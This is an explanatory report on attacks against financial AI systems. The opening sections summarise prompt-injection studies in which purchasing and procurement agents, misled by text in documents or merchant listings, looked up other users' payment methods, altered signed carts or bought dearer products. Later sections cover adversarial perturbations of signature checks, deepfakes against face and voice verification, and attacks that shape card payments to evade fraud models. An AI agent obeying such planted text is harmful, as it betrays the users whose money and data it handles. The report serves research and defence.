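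Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested prompt injection on six kinds of industrial paperwork, including procurement, where a model extracts data from suppliers' quotes. The attacks succeeded in 62.8% of procurement trials. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet and above 83% for three small open models. The most effective attack told the model that a fact in the document was wrong and needed changing. It succeeded in 45% of trials even on Claude Sonnet. But in half of all trials, the researchers added the instruction to the user's own request, which a supplier could not normally do. When the instruction was in the document, the average success rate was 57.0%.

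Models seem less likely to follow instructions that arrive as an image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) attacked agents doing simulated banking tasks, then converted the text containing the attacks into images. They pooled every attack found by two automated methods and by seven experts, who spent 144 hours on the work, and counted a task as compromised if any attack in the pool succeeded.

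| Model | Attack as text | Same pool of attacks as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, in which models mostly learn to follow written requests and to describe pictures. Scanned invoices are still a risk, because some models obeyed many of the instructions in images, and the researchers state that their method offers no protection when the attacker's document is already a picture.

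Success rates also depend heavily on what researchers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. To count as a success, an attempt had to both cause a harmful action and conceal it. Zhang and colleagues instead measured whether any attack in a large pool worked. A criminal who can send many invoices does not need a high success rate, since a rate of 0.5% would give about five successes in a thousand attempts.

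### Purchasing agents misled by a merchant

Louck and colleagues tested an agent that can make purchases. Under AP2, cryptographic signatures let each party verify that nobody has altered the user's request, the cart or the payment, but the signatures do not show why the agent put a particular item in the cart. The researchers ran AP2's sample software with an honest user and a dishonest merchant who controlled the text of their own product listings.

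| Effect of the merchant's text | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| The signed cart had an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 50 | 56% |
| The agent chose a dearer product because of a false claim | 90 | 73.3% |

All three results come from Google's inexpensive Flash-Lite models, which the sample agents use by default. The researchers improved the wording of the instructions over three rounds. The first versions succeeded in 32% of attempts to look up another user's payment methods and 14% of attempts to corrupt the cart.

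The false claim about a product is the kind of lie a dishonest salesperson might tell, such as that the cheaper product is no longer available. It contains no instruction, so it is not prompt injection in the strict sense. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and 41.1% of the time on GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 acted on it in only 1.2% of trials, and often checked with the merchant or suggested another product instead.

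The researchers also tested false claims on Google's consumer assistant. It rejected a claim pasted into the chat in all eight trials. When it fetched a web page containing the claim, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 out of 12 trials, depending on the wording. The researchers measured only recommendations, not completed purchases.

Two simple limits can block some of the damage. Louck and colleagues took them from the sample agent that buys in the user's absence and applied them to attacks that had already succeeded. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments redirected to the attacker, and a cap at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated charges. In the shopping tests in *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), instructions hidden in reviews and product details succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks on the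 shopper often left the requested purchase intact, so the shopper could receive the right goods and not suspect anything else had happened.

Checks on the payment are less effective at stopping a false claim. Louck and colleagues compared 68 shopping carts, which AI agents had filled after relying on a false claim, with the merchant's listings. These checks rejected none of the carts, because each contained a product that the merchant really offered, at the advertised price. Similarly, a washed cheque has a clearly written amount that amount-recognition software (CAR and LAR) reads correctly.

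## Fooling signature, face and voice checks

To check who is asking for money, banks compare the signature on a cheque with signatures on file, a selfie with a passport photo, or a caller's voice with an earlier recording. A man in Amsterdam got past a large bank's face check dozens of times with edited photos, and cloned voices have fooled a voice-matching model in tests. The known crimes relied on imitating a real person, while perturbations aimed at a model's weaknesses seem to have been used only in research so far.

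### From a similarity score to a decision

A verification system converts each sample into a list of numbers, usually with a neural network trained to give similar lists for samples from the same person. It then measures how similar the two lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for lists *a* and *b* is

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a customer's stored sample is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If a new sample from the same customer gives (4, 3), the similarity score is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A stranger whose sample gives (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. Real lists often contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The system accepts anyone whose score reaches a threshold.

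Nobody signs, looks or sounds exactly the same twice, so some genuine customers score lower than some strangers. Here are invented scores for ten attempts by customers and ten by strangers:

- Customers: 0.52, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.73, 0.75, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85, 0.90
- Strangers: 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.57, 0.64

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Customers refused |
|---|---|---|
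| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false refusals. At 0.60, both rates are 10%. Researchers call this shared rate the equal error rate and often use it to compare systems, although a bank may prefer a different threshold.

These strangers made no effort to resemble the customer. An attacker who tries to pass as the customer can raise the score in two ways. One is imitation, which makes the sample look or sound more like the customer and so may also fool a person. The other is perturbation, which exploits the model's calculations and can work even when a person sees no resemblance to the customer.

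### Perturbed signatures

Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, tested perturbations against signature checks. One scenario they considered was a banking app that accepts a picture of a cheque. They used four collections of signatures from 350 people in total, whom they split into customers of the targeted system and others whose signatures the attacker could study.

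Each customer had a small classifier, trained on five of their genuine signatures and five from each of the other customers. The classifier scored each new signature, and all customers shared one threshold, set at the equal error rate. The better system, which used a neural network to turn signatures into numbers, had an equal error rate of 5% to 12%, depending on the signature collection. A skilled forger would therefore get past that system about 5% to 12% of the time without any perturbation.

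The attacks started from forgeries that the system had rejected. Some were skilled imitations, and others were another person's genuine signature. The strongest method uses the model's internals to look for a small change that reverses the decision. The table shows how often it turned a rejection into an acceptance.

| What the attacker had | Another person's signature | Skilled imitation |
|---|---|---|
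| Full knowledge of the system | 95–97% | 99–100% |
| The neural network, but not the signatures used to train the classifiers | 47–75% | 72–83% |
| Neither | 0% | About 2% |

The attacker in the last row is closest to an outsider, but still had the advantage of knowing the network's design and training procedure and having some of the customer's genuine signatures. Even so, the perturbation made the network accept only about one in fifty of the imitations it had rejected. An outsider would probably gain more from practising the signature.

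Hafemann and colleagues also tried two methods that use only the system's score or its decision. Against the neural network, these methods never worked on another person's signature and worked on at most 3.5% of imitations. The methods stopped after 1,000 steps, about a tenth of the queries that the 2020 attack needed for a cheque, so a longer search might do better. An older system with hand-designed measurements accepted 37% to 46% of the perturbed forgeries in one version and none in another.

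Making the system refuse a genuine signature was much easier. An attacker with access to neither the network nor the training signatures could do it 60% to 64% of the time with a simple method. Someone could use this to write a cheque that the recipient accepts but cannot cash. To commit theft, though, the attacker needs the system to accept a forged signature.

Changes that got forgeries accepted were often visible as noise around the pen strokes. Removing faint marks from the background, much as binarisation does, cut the strongest attack's success rate to zero on other people's signatures and to 12–14% on imitations, even though the attacker knew everything else about the system.

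The researchers also tested a network trained on perturbed signatures to make it more resistant. An attacker starting from another person's signature then needed a perturbation nearly twice as strong, but stronger perturbations were more likely to survive the cleaning. With both defences in place, between 45% and 63% of these attacks worked, compared with none with cleaning alone. A bank would have to test such defences together, because adding one can weaken another. Hafemann and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the cleaning can allow for it.

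All of these attacks altered digital images. An attacker working on paper can add ink but not remove it, and in early experiments, attacks with that restriction needed about 50% more noise.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on image-recognition systems, reports that perturbations succeed notably more often on poor-quality signatures. This matters for cheques because a phone photo, once binarised, may preserve little of a signature's detail. The survey also reports that training on perturbed examples does not give enough protection. *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)* (2024) uses a neural network to forge signatures by imitation, and also describes a black-box attack that alters only selected regions of a signature.

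Cheque thieves have little need to manipulate signature-checking models, because a washed or counterfeit cheque can already carry the customer's real signature or a copy of it.

### Face checks at account opening

A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) divides the check into two tests. One compares the face in the document with the applicant's face. The other, called liveness detection, tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. It may look for signs of a fake in the video, or ask the applicant to turn their head or smile.

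A deepfake is an image, video or recording of a person, made or altered with machine learning. Software can now replace one person's face with another's in live video. If the impostor turns their head when asked, the victim's face turns too, so the same fake can pass both the face match and the check that a live person is present.

In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo or a mask. In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds false video into the data stream in place of what the camera sees. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, covers only presentation attacks, so a bank choosing a product cannot take a good result under it as evidence that the product detects injected video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a separate European specification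 for injection attacks. Another European standard, for services such as issuing digital certificates, requires independent tests under that specification.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on injected video. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with their faces swapped for one of 24 other people's. The researchers made the swaps with two publicly available programs. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order.

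The system accepted two attacks (2.8%) and refused genuine users in four sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be as high as 10%. The figures also leave out sessions that timed out, so a bank using this system might turn away more than 11% of genuine customers once the slow ones are counted.

Even refusing 11% of real customers would be a serious problem for a bank. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications and 1% use a swapped face. At the measured rates, it would accept 28 of the 1,000 fakes and refuse about 11,000 real customers. About eleven in twelve refusals would be mistakes, and somebody would have to review them.

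Random gestures helped overall. Firc and colleagues measured how often their detector scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose from 87.8% when people held still to 98.8% averaged over the gestures. This result is more encouraging because the detector had never been trained on the two programs.

Turning or leaning the head seemed to help the detector, but the sample was too small to be sure. Smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. When volunteers covered part of the face with a hand, the detector did worse against one of the programs than when they held still (84.0% compared with 91.0%). This may be because that program could keep a hand visible in front of the swapped face, but the researchers did not test it without this feature. A gesture that exposes fakes now may stop working as the software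 improves.

Attack sessions also took longer. The median time per gesture was 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Part of the delay came from the face-swapping software, and a faster computer could shorten it. A bank's customers will also vary more than the six volunteers did.

### Edited selfies at ABN AMRO

The bank in the Amsterdam case, ABN AMRO, asked applicants for photo identification and a selfie. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports from the trial that the man got past the check with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had sent a copy of their identification in response to an advertisement for a flat.

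The fraud was discovered when an application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face. It is unclear whether software or an employee noticed the mismatch. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes and claimed that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated them.

An Amsterdam court convicted a man in June 2026 of defrauding ABN Amro with deepfakes. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) reports that he opened 47 accounts in 2025 and was sentenced to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. He must also pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

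The compensation does not measure the harm to other victims. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that the scheme lasted months and that criminals used the accounts for, among other things, helpdesk fraud, in which they pose as bank staff. Cheque thieves can use such accounts too, so a weak face check at one bank can help criminals steal from customers of another.

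About a year earlier, this kind of fraud had seemed remote to the Dutch government. When a member of parliament asked about reports that hackers were copying people's faces and emptying their bank accounts, the finance minister pointed out that the reported incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

The ABN AMRO reports describe selfies and do not establish that the man defeated a test involving movement. A Spanish case comes closer. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) covers the arrest of a man who allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. He targeted a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to prove their identity online and sign documents. Police caught him after the face-changing software briefly failed and the camera recorded his real face.

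*What Is Real?*, from the US Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement, warns banks that deepfakes can now pass face recognition and liveness checks when someone opens an account, and can also fool human reviewers. It focuses mainly on synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details. If a criminal generates both the document photo and the selfie from the same invented face, the system can correctly match them and still accept a person who does not exist.

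### Voice checks in telephone banking

Some banks identify callers by voice. The customer records a sample, which the system turns into a list of numbers called a voiceprint, and the voice on later calls has to match it. Cloning software can imitate a person's voice from recordings of their speech.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well voice checks resist cloned voices. The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese online bank WeBank, took 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They then produced 20 minutes of cloned speech per speaker with each of three free programs and compared the clones with the real voices.

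The researchers set a strict threshold, at which the system should accept only one stranger in 10,000. The system was good at telling people apart, but the clones sounded so much like the people they imitated that it accepted 43.1% of attempts with speech from the least successful cloning program, 56.2% from the next and 82.7% from the best.

A threshold high enough to refuse most voice clones from the best program would also refuse many real customers. Those clones had an average similarity of 0.679, while two genuine recordings of the same speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

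The experiment used a research model, not the commercial systems the paper's abstract refers to, so the percentages do not apply directly to any bank. The researchers also did not play the clones over a telephone line, where poor sound could either hide a clone's flaws or make it a worse match. Security audits provide better evidence about banks. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that independent testers got past banks' voice checks with speech from readily available cloning tools.

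Thieves have also used AI impersonation to steal very large sums. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram. CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition, attributes the loss to a call with a cloned voice. It is unclear whether the bank's automated checks played any part. A person who trusts a familiar voice can approve a transfer without any voiceprint system.

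### Imitations in crime, perturbations in research

The cases at ABN AMRO and Fideuram and the alleged attempts in Spain all appear to be imitations. The reports describe faked faces, messages or voices of real people, and none mentions a perturbation calculated to change a model's score. Such a perturbation could go unnoticed, but criminals have much the same reasons to prefer imitation here as they do to prefer ordinary forgery on cheques.

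Researchers have nevertheless shown that perturbations can defeat face checks. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes changes, too small for people to notice, that stop a system from matching two pictures of the same person. As with signatures, this causes a false refusal and does not by itself let an impostor in. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an attack that projects calculated patterns of light onto a live face, so the attacker does not have to alter an image file. According to the survey, this approach threatens identity services even when the attacker has only black-box access.

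Perturbations and imitations require different defences. A comparison model that resists perturbations can still accept a convincing imitation, just as a better cheque reader can still accept a washed cheque. To stop imitations, a bank needs evidence that the sample came from a living person at that moment. Liveness checks and deepfake detectors are meant to provide this evidence, but a fraudster could add a perturbation to a deepfake to get it past the detector.

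### Detectors outside the laboratory

Banks have begun to check what customers send for signs of AI. FedPayments Improvement lists tools that search images for unusual pixels, inspect files for traces of the software that made them, and look for inconsistencies in audio and video, but it gives no figures for how many fakes they catch. CaraComp reports that banks are adding callbacks to the customer, in-app confirmation, delays and a second approver for large transfers. These measures can stop a payment even if nobody recognises the voice as fake.

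Detectors tend to perform much worse on fakes from programs that were not in their training data, and a criminal can choose such a program. Hong and colleagues trained a fake-speech detector that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the three programs used in training. On speech from eight other systems, the rate rose to 24.84%. At the threshold that gives this rate, a bank would flag about a quarter of its real callers and miss about a quarter of the fakes. The second test was small, with 157 real and 169 synthetic recordings.

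Background noise had almost as large an effect, raising the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but it was easier to correct. Training the detector on noisy recordings brought the rate down to 2.55%. A bank can prepare for noise because it knows what its calls sound like, but it cannot collect examples from software that does not exist yet. Hong and colleagues conclude that a voiceprint alone is unlikely to provide reliable protection.

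Commercial liveness checks have also done poorly in tests. Firc and colleagues cite earlier research in which deployed systems accepted injected video, even though the vendors advertised tests that required the user to act. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* cites work showing that an animated face made from a single photo can pass representative commercial services. Some of this research is several years old, and vendors have had time to respond. But banks appear to publish almost nothing about how many fakes their checks stop or miss, so outsiders cannot tell how much the products have improved.

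*When AI Meets Wall Street* recommends checking where the video came from instead of asking the applicant for more gestures, because face-swapping software can reproduce gestures in real time. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* tests a related idea, recording the phone's movements during the selfie as further evidence that the capture is genuine. Its attacks were simplified stand-ins, and the paper describes the result as an initial benchmark that falls short of a full injection test.

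Stricter checks also push more customers onto the bank's fallback checks. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* notes that illness, stress, background noise and a poor connection can all affect how well a real caller's voice matches. Systems that lock such a caller out typically fall back on a PIN, security questions or a conversation with an agent. An impostor who fails the voice check may be offered the same alternatives, and could pass with stolen personal details.

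## Card payments shaped to pass fraud detection

When someone pays by card, the bank's fraud model receives a row of numbers and categories describing the payment. A thief can choose some of these, such as the amount. In 2025, researchers built software that learned which payments to attempt by seeing only which ones a fraud detector accepted. On simulated data, it got 97% of its payments past one kind of model but only 28% past another, where it did hardly better than a much simpler method. No one appears to have published a test of such an attack on a bank's live system.

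### From a payment to a score

Part of the row comes directly from the payment, such as its amount, time, merchant and country. The bank's software calculates the rest, called aggregated features, from earlier payments, because a purchase that is normal for one customer may be strange for another. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues list examples for online bank transfers, including the number and total value of a customer's payments over the past hour, day or month, and whether the payee is new. Card systems may also keep a history of each payment terminal. The model turns the whole row into a score.

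Here is an invented model with one feature that a thief controls and one that is fixed:

score = amount ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 × *n*

The fixed feature *n* is 1 if the customer has never used the card online, and 0 otherwise. The bank refuses any online payment that scores 0.8 or more. A thief's $600 payment scores 0.6 on a card with *n* = 0, so it goes through. On a card with *n* = 1, the same payment scores 1.1 and the bank refuses it. If the thief lowers the amount to $250, the score drops to 0.75 and the payment goes through. But if the model multiplied *n* by 0.9 instead of 0.5, the bank would refuse every online payment on that card, however small.

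This thief can adjust only the payment amount, and lowering it reduces how much they steal, whereas someone altering an image file can change every pixel without giving anything up. The thief also may not know *n*.

Aggregated features also make the attack harder, because one payment changes several of them together. A second $250 purchase raises both the day's total and the number of payments. Attack methods designed for images adjust each feature separately, so they can produce a row that no payment could cause, such as one with a daily total smaller than the payment. Carminati and colleagues point out that an outsider can submit only payments, not finished rows. The attacker has to find a payment that produces the desired row, and often none exists.

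A payment is easier to manipulate than a picture in another respect. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) note in *FRAUD-RLA* that investigators look only at the few payments the system ranks as most suspicious. The thief therefore has no reason to keep the changes small. A payment record also contains no visible noise that could reveal the attack, although the customer may still notice the charge later.

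### Learning from accepted and refused payments

Lunghi and colleagues argue that earlier attacks assume the attacker has too much access. Attacks designed for images query the model many times to refine a single input, but a card thief cannot practise because every query is an attempted theft. Other attacks train a substitute model on past payments labelled as genuine or fraudulent, but a thief would struggle to obtain that data.

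The closest earlier work, by Carminati and colleagues, assumes that the attacker knows roughly a month of the victim's past payments, for example from malware on the victim's device. Getting this history is much harder than stealing a card number, and harder to repeat on thousands of people. It also doesn't include the history of the terminal, which malware on a customer's device would not reveal.

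Lunghi and colleagues used six requirements to compare families of attacks, and only their own met all six. However, they chose the requirements themselves, and the list omits some obstacles they acknowledge elsewhere, such as late feedback.

The FRAUD-RLA attack uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward it receives. The attack divides a payment's features into those the thief can set, those the thief knows but cannot change, and those the thief does not know. In each round, the software receives the known features of a new payment and chooses values for the ones the thief can set. Its reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if the detector refuses it. The software then becomes more likely to make choices like the accepted ones.

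The attack software has to balance repeating a payment pattern that works, which brings in money now, against trying a new one, which may work better but risks a refusal. Failures during learning count against the attack because the goal is to maximise successful frauds from the first attempt onwards.

This design also explains why FRAUD-RLA can work without a confidence score. It learns from thousands of attempts which payments tend to go through, rather than reworking a refused payment until it is accepted. The 2020 attack on cheque readers had to improve one particular image, so it needed a score to show whether each changed pixel had helped.

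The researchers tested it on simulated card payments, a public dataset of real European card payments from 2013, and artificial clusters of points. The detector combined either a neural network or a random forest with a fixed rule that refused payments with extreme values. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests.

For comparison, the researchers also tested imitation, which draws values at random from a statistical description of genuine payments. This gave it an advantage over FRAUD-RLA, which did not have that data. The table shows the average share of fraudulent payments accepted over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, and the result of the best imitation method.

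| Data and features controlled | Model | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, payment details only | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, all features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, payment details only | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, a quarter of features | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
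| Real, a quarter of features | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The "payment details only" rows are closest to the case of a thief with stolen card numbers, who knows neither the customer's history nor the terminal's. Without any attack, the random forest missed 18% of ordinary simulated frauds and the neural network missed 19%. Compared with those rates, FRAUD-RLA gained little against the random forest but made the neural network almost useless.

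The results on real payments look worse for the random forest, but they are harder to interpret. The dataset's publishers had blended the original features to protect confidentiality, so Lunghi and colleagues had to pick at random which of the blended features the attacker could control. A real thief might control features that are far less useful for evading detection.

The detectors also differ from a bank's because half of the payments in every dataset were fraudulent. Judging by its reported accuracy, the random forest for simulated payments would refuse about 4% of genuine ones. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, it would wrongly refuse about 40 genuine payments for each fraudulent one. A bank would need a more lenient cut-off, which would let more fraud through even before anyone attacked the model.

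It is also unclear whether tree-based models are safer in general. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used a different attack on three types of model. On online payments, the tree-based model was the least robust of the three when they counted every altered record, and the most robust when they excluded the impossible ones. They describe tree-based models as a common choice for fraud detection, but some payment companies use neural networks.

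### Whether an attack on one model fools another

A thief who cannot experiment on a bank's model might build an attack on a different model and hope that it transfers to the bank's. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Foe for Fraud*, using the same 2013 dataset of 284,807 payments, 492 of them fraudulent. They started with white-box access to a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features, much like the invented example, and converts the total into a probability. They then used the fast gradient sign method, which here shifts features instead of pixels, to alter frauds that the model had caught.

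The share of frauds that the model detected fell from 92% to 56%. Fok and colleagues tested 36 of the altered records it had misclassified on a random forest, which works quite differently. The forest misclassified 34 of them, or 94%. It had missed only about 5% of unaltered frauds, so the alterations must account for most of these errors.

That transfer rate is high, but both models had learned from the same dataset. A thief would have to train the first model on other data, so the two models might differ much more.

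The altered records also don't resemble any payment a thief could submit. Twenty-eight of the 30 features are blended, and outsiders don't know which real payment would produce a given set of values. In the paper's example, the amount and time barely change, while many of the blended features shift by more than their original size. The experiment shows that models trained on the same data can share weaknesses, but not that a thief can exploit those weaknesses by choosing an amount or a time.

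Carminati and colleagues studied a more realistic kind of transfer in 2020. Their attacker could submit only ordinary transfers, and trained a substitute model to predict which ones the bank would accept. In the black-box version, the training data came from an old leak or another bank. Between 60% and 100% of the fraudulent transfers escaped detection, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the target did not help much unless the attacker knew everything.

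The data came from a real banking group and covered about a million transfers between 2012 and 2015. However, the researchers had replaced the real frauds with invented ones based on experts' descriptions of typical attacks. They attacked detectors they ran themselves, not the bank's live system. Carminati, Polino and colleagues had earlier tested fraud disguised as normal behaviour on data from one of the largest Italian banks, in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018).

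### Impossible records and realistic tests

These weaknesses are common in research on tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns). *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed new attacks, five of them on financial applications. All 53 measured whether the attack fooled a model, but only 19 tried it on a model with defences, 15 tested whether it transferred to other models, and one measured success by how much money the bank lost.

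Most of the studies, 44 of them, considered in some form whether an altered record could exist. Only 13 covered all three kinds of rule that the reviewers looked for: which fields an attacker may change, what values each field may take, and how fields must relate to each other. FRAUD-RLA restricts the fields but leaves out categories, such as the type of merchant. Fok and colleagues enforced none of these rules.

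Many studies also borrowed from image research the idea that an attack should make only small changes, and 34 of them included a numerical distance in the attack's objective. This is a reasonable way to keep changes to pixels invisible. But in a table, changing a single field from "employed" to "unemployed" describes a very different borrower. Some researchers in the review argue that the size of the change doesn't matter for security as long as the attacker can make it and gets what they want.

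Zeng and colleagues measured how much these choices affect the results. They had white-box access to a neural network and attacked it in three ways on several public datasets. First, they allowed any small change and afterwards discarded impossible records, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Next, they corrected impossible records at every step of the attack. Finally, they also restricted changes to fields that an attacker could plausibly control. The table gives the average number of possible records that changed the model's answer.

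| Restriction on the attack | Online payments | Simulated card payments | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible records removed afterwards | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Record corrected at every step | 93.7 | 17.0 | 2,071.0 |
| Corrected, and only the attacker's fields | 4.3 | 13.0 | 2,832.3 |

The test sample for online payments contained roughly 410 frauds. Even if all 4.3 changed answers were frauds that the model had previously caught, the attack would have helped only about 1% of the frauds evade detection. Much of the information the model used was outside the attacker's control.

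Loan applicants have more influence because they supply details such as their income and the purpose of the loan. The effect was less severe in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), where attacks limited to changeable features caused a moderate loss of accuracy. The chance that a logistic regression model ranked a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one fell from 90.4% to 86.2%.

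The low figure for online payments may understate the risk. Zeng and colleagues allowed only small changes, as in research on images, but a real thief could halve the amount. They acknowledge that the limit does not represent what an attack costs or earns. FRAUD-RLA had no such limit, which may be one reason it did much better against neural networks.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the 2013 dataset cannot be used to check for impossible records, because its blended features have no known meaning. FRAUD-RLA and the transfer experiment both used this dataset. Simulated data with meaningful features may be more informative than real data of this kind for testing what thieves can do with a payment.

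### Thieves who already react to refusals

The best evidence from a live system concerns defence. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with Ant International, a large payment company. They inferred which rewards would explain the recorded behaviour of real fraudsters. They then used those rewards to generate artificial fraud sequences, including reactions to refusals, and added them to the training data for the company's detectors.

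A 30-day test on part of the company's live traffic compared two detectors with and without this extra training. The measure was the share of frauds that fell among the 2% of payments each detector scored as riskiest. With the training, that share rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The system caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, about $25 per payment.

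A thief does not necessarily need a laboratory attack like FRAUD-RLA to get past a good detector. Even with the extra training, more than half of the frauds in these figures fell outside the riskiest 2%, and as far as is known, nobody had used an algorithm to hide them. Rules and blacklists screen payments before the model does, so the frauds that reach it may be the harder ones to detect.

Some thieves already learn from refusals by trial and error. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes real payment histories in which people retried a refused payment at the same merchant after changing some of the details, typically within about five minutes. In one example, the third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. He et al. found a similar pattern of rapid retries in 3.95% of histories that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a genuine payment. The pattern is a useful warning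 sign, but if 1% of histories ended in fraud, only about 14% of those with the pattern would be fraudulent.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* also describes account nurturing, in which a criminal makes ordinary-looking payments before misusing an account. A thief with a stolen card cannot change the customer's past payments, but a criminal who controls an account for months, perhaps one opened with a false identity, can create a suitable history. This makes aggregated features less secure than assumed in the experiments, although creating the history takes time and money.

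### What the experiments leave out

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) described the practical obstacles attackers face two years before FRAUD-RLA. One author worked at the payment processor Worldline. The paper's main point was that an attacker has a limited supply of cards, each of which costs money and may stop working after a refused payment.

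FRAUD-RLA partly includes this limit, because it counts every failure and treats a refusal as blocking the card. However, it always gives the software another payment to attempt and assigns no cost to a lost card. In tests on simulated payments where the software controlled only the payment details, about 2,880 of 4,000 attempts failed against the random forest, compared with about 120 of 4,000 against the neural network. Neither the transfer experiment nor *FraudBench* includes the cost of refusals.

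Fixed rules are another obstacle, since a bank may refuse a card after several quick payments, whatever the model's score. The only rule in FRAUD-RLA's tests was the one against extreme values, and its designers say they left out limits on payment frequency. Fok and colleagues used no rules besides the model. Zeng and colleagues checked only that records were possible and, in some tests, that the attacker could have changed the relevant fields.

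Banks also retrain their models, so a pattern that works this month may fail the next. None of the three studies included retraining, and FRAUD-RLA attacked the same model in all 4,000 attempts. An attacker with plenty of cards might still finish before the bank updates its model. Retraining can also let criminals poison the training data, an attack Paladini, Monti and colleagues study in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*.

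Finally, a payment's outcome may not be clear for weeks. The 2023 paper by Lunghi and colleagues points out that an accepted payment can still lead an investigator to block the card later, so a thief who treats every acceptance as a success may learn the wrong lesson. FRAUD-RLA received an immediate and final answer for each payment. The FRAUD-RLA paper lists delayed feedback as future work and states that the attack is not an immediate threat to any real system.

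The delay affects the bank as well, because it often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of e-commerce payments made between April and July 2026, used fraud labels as they stood on 1 September, a month after the last payment. A model retrained before such labels arrive may learn from successful frauds as if they were genuine purchases.

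## Safeguards and how to estimate the risk

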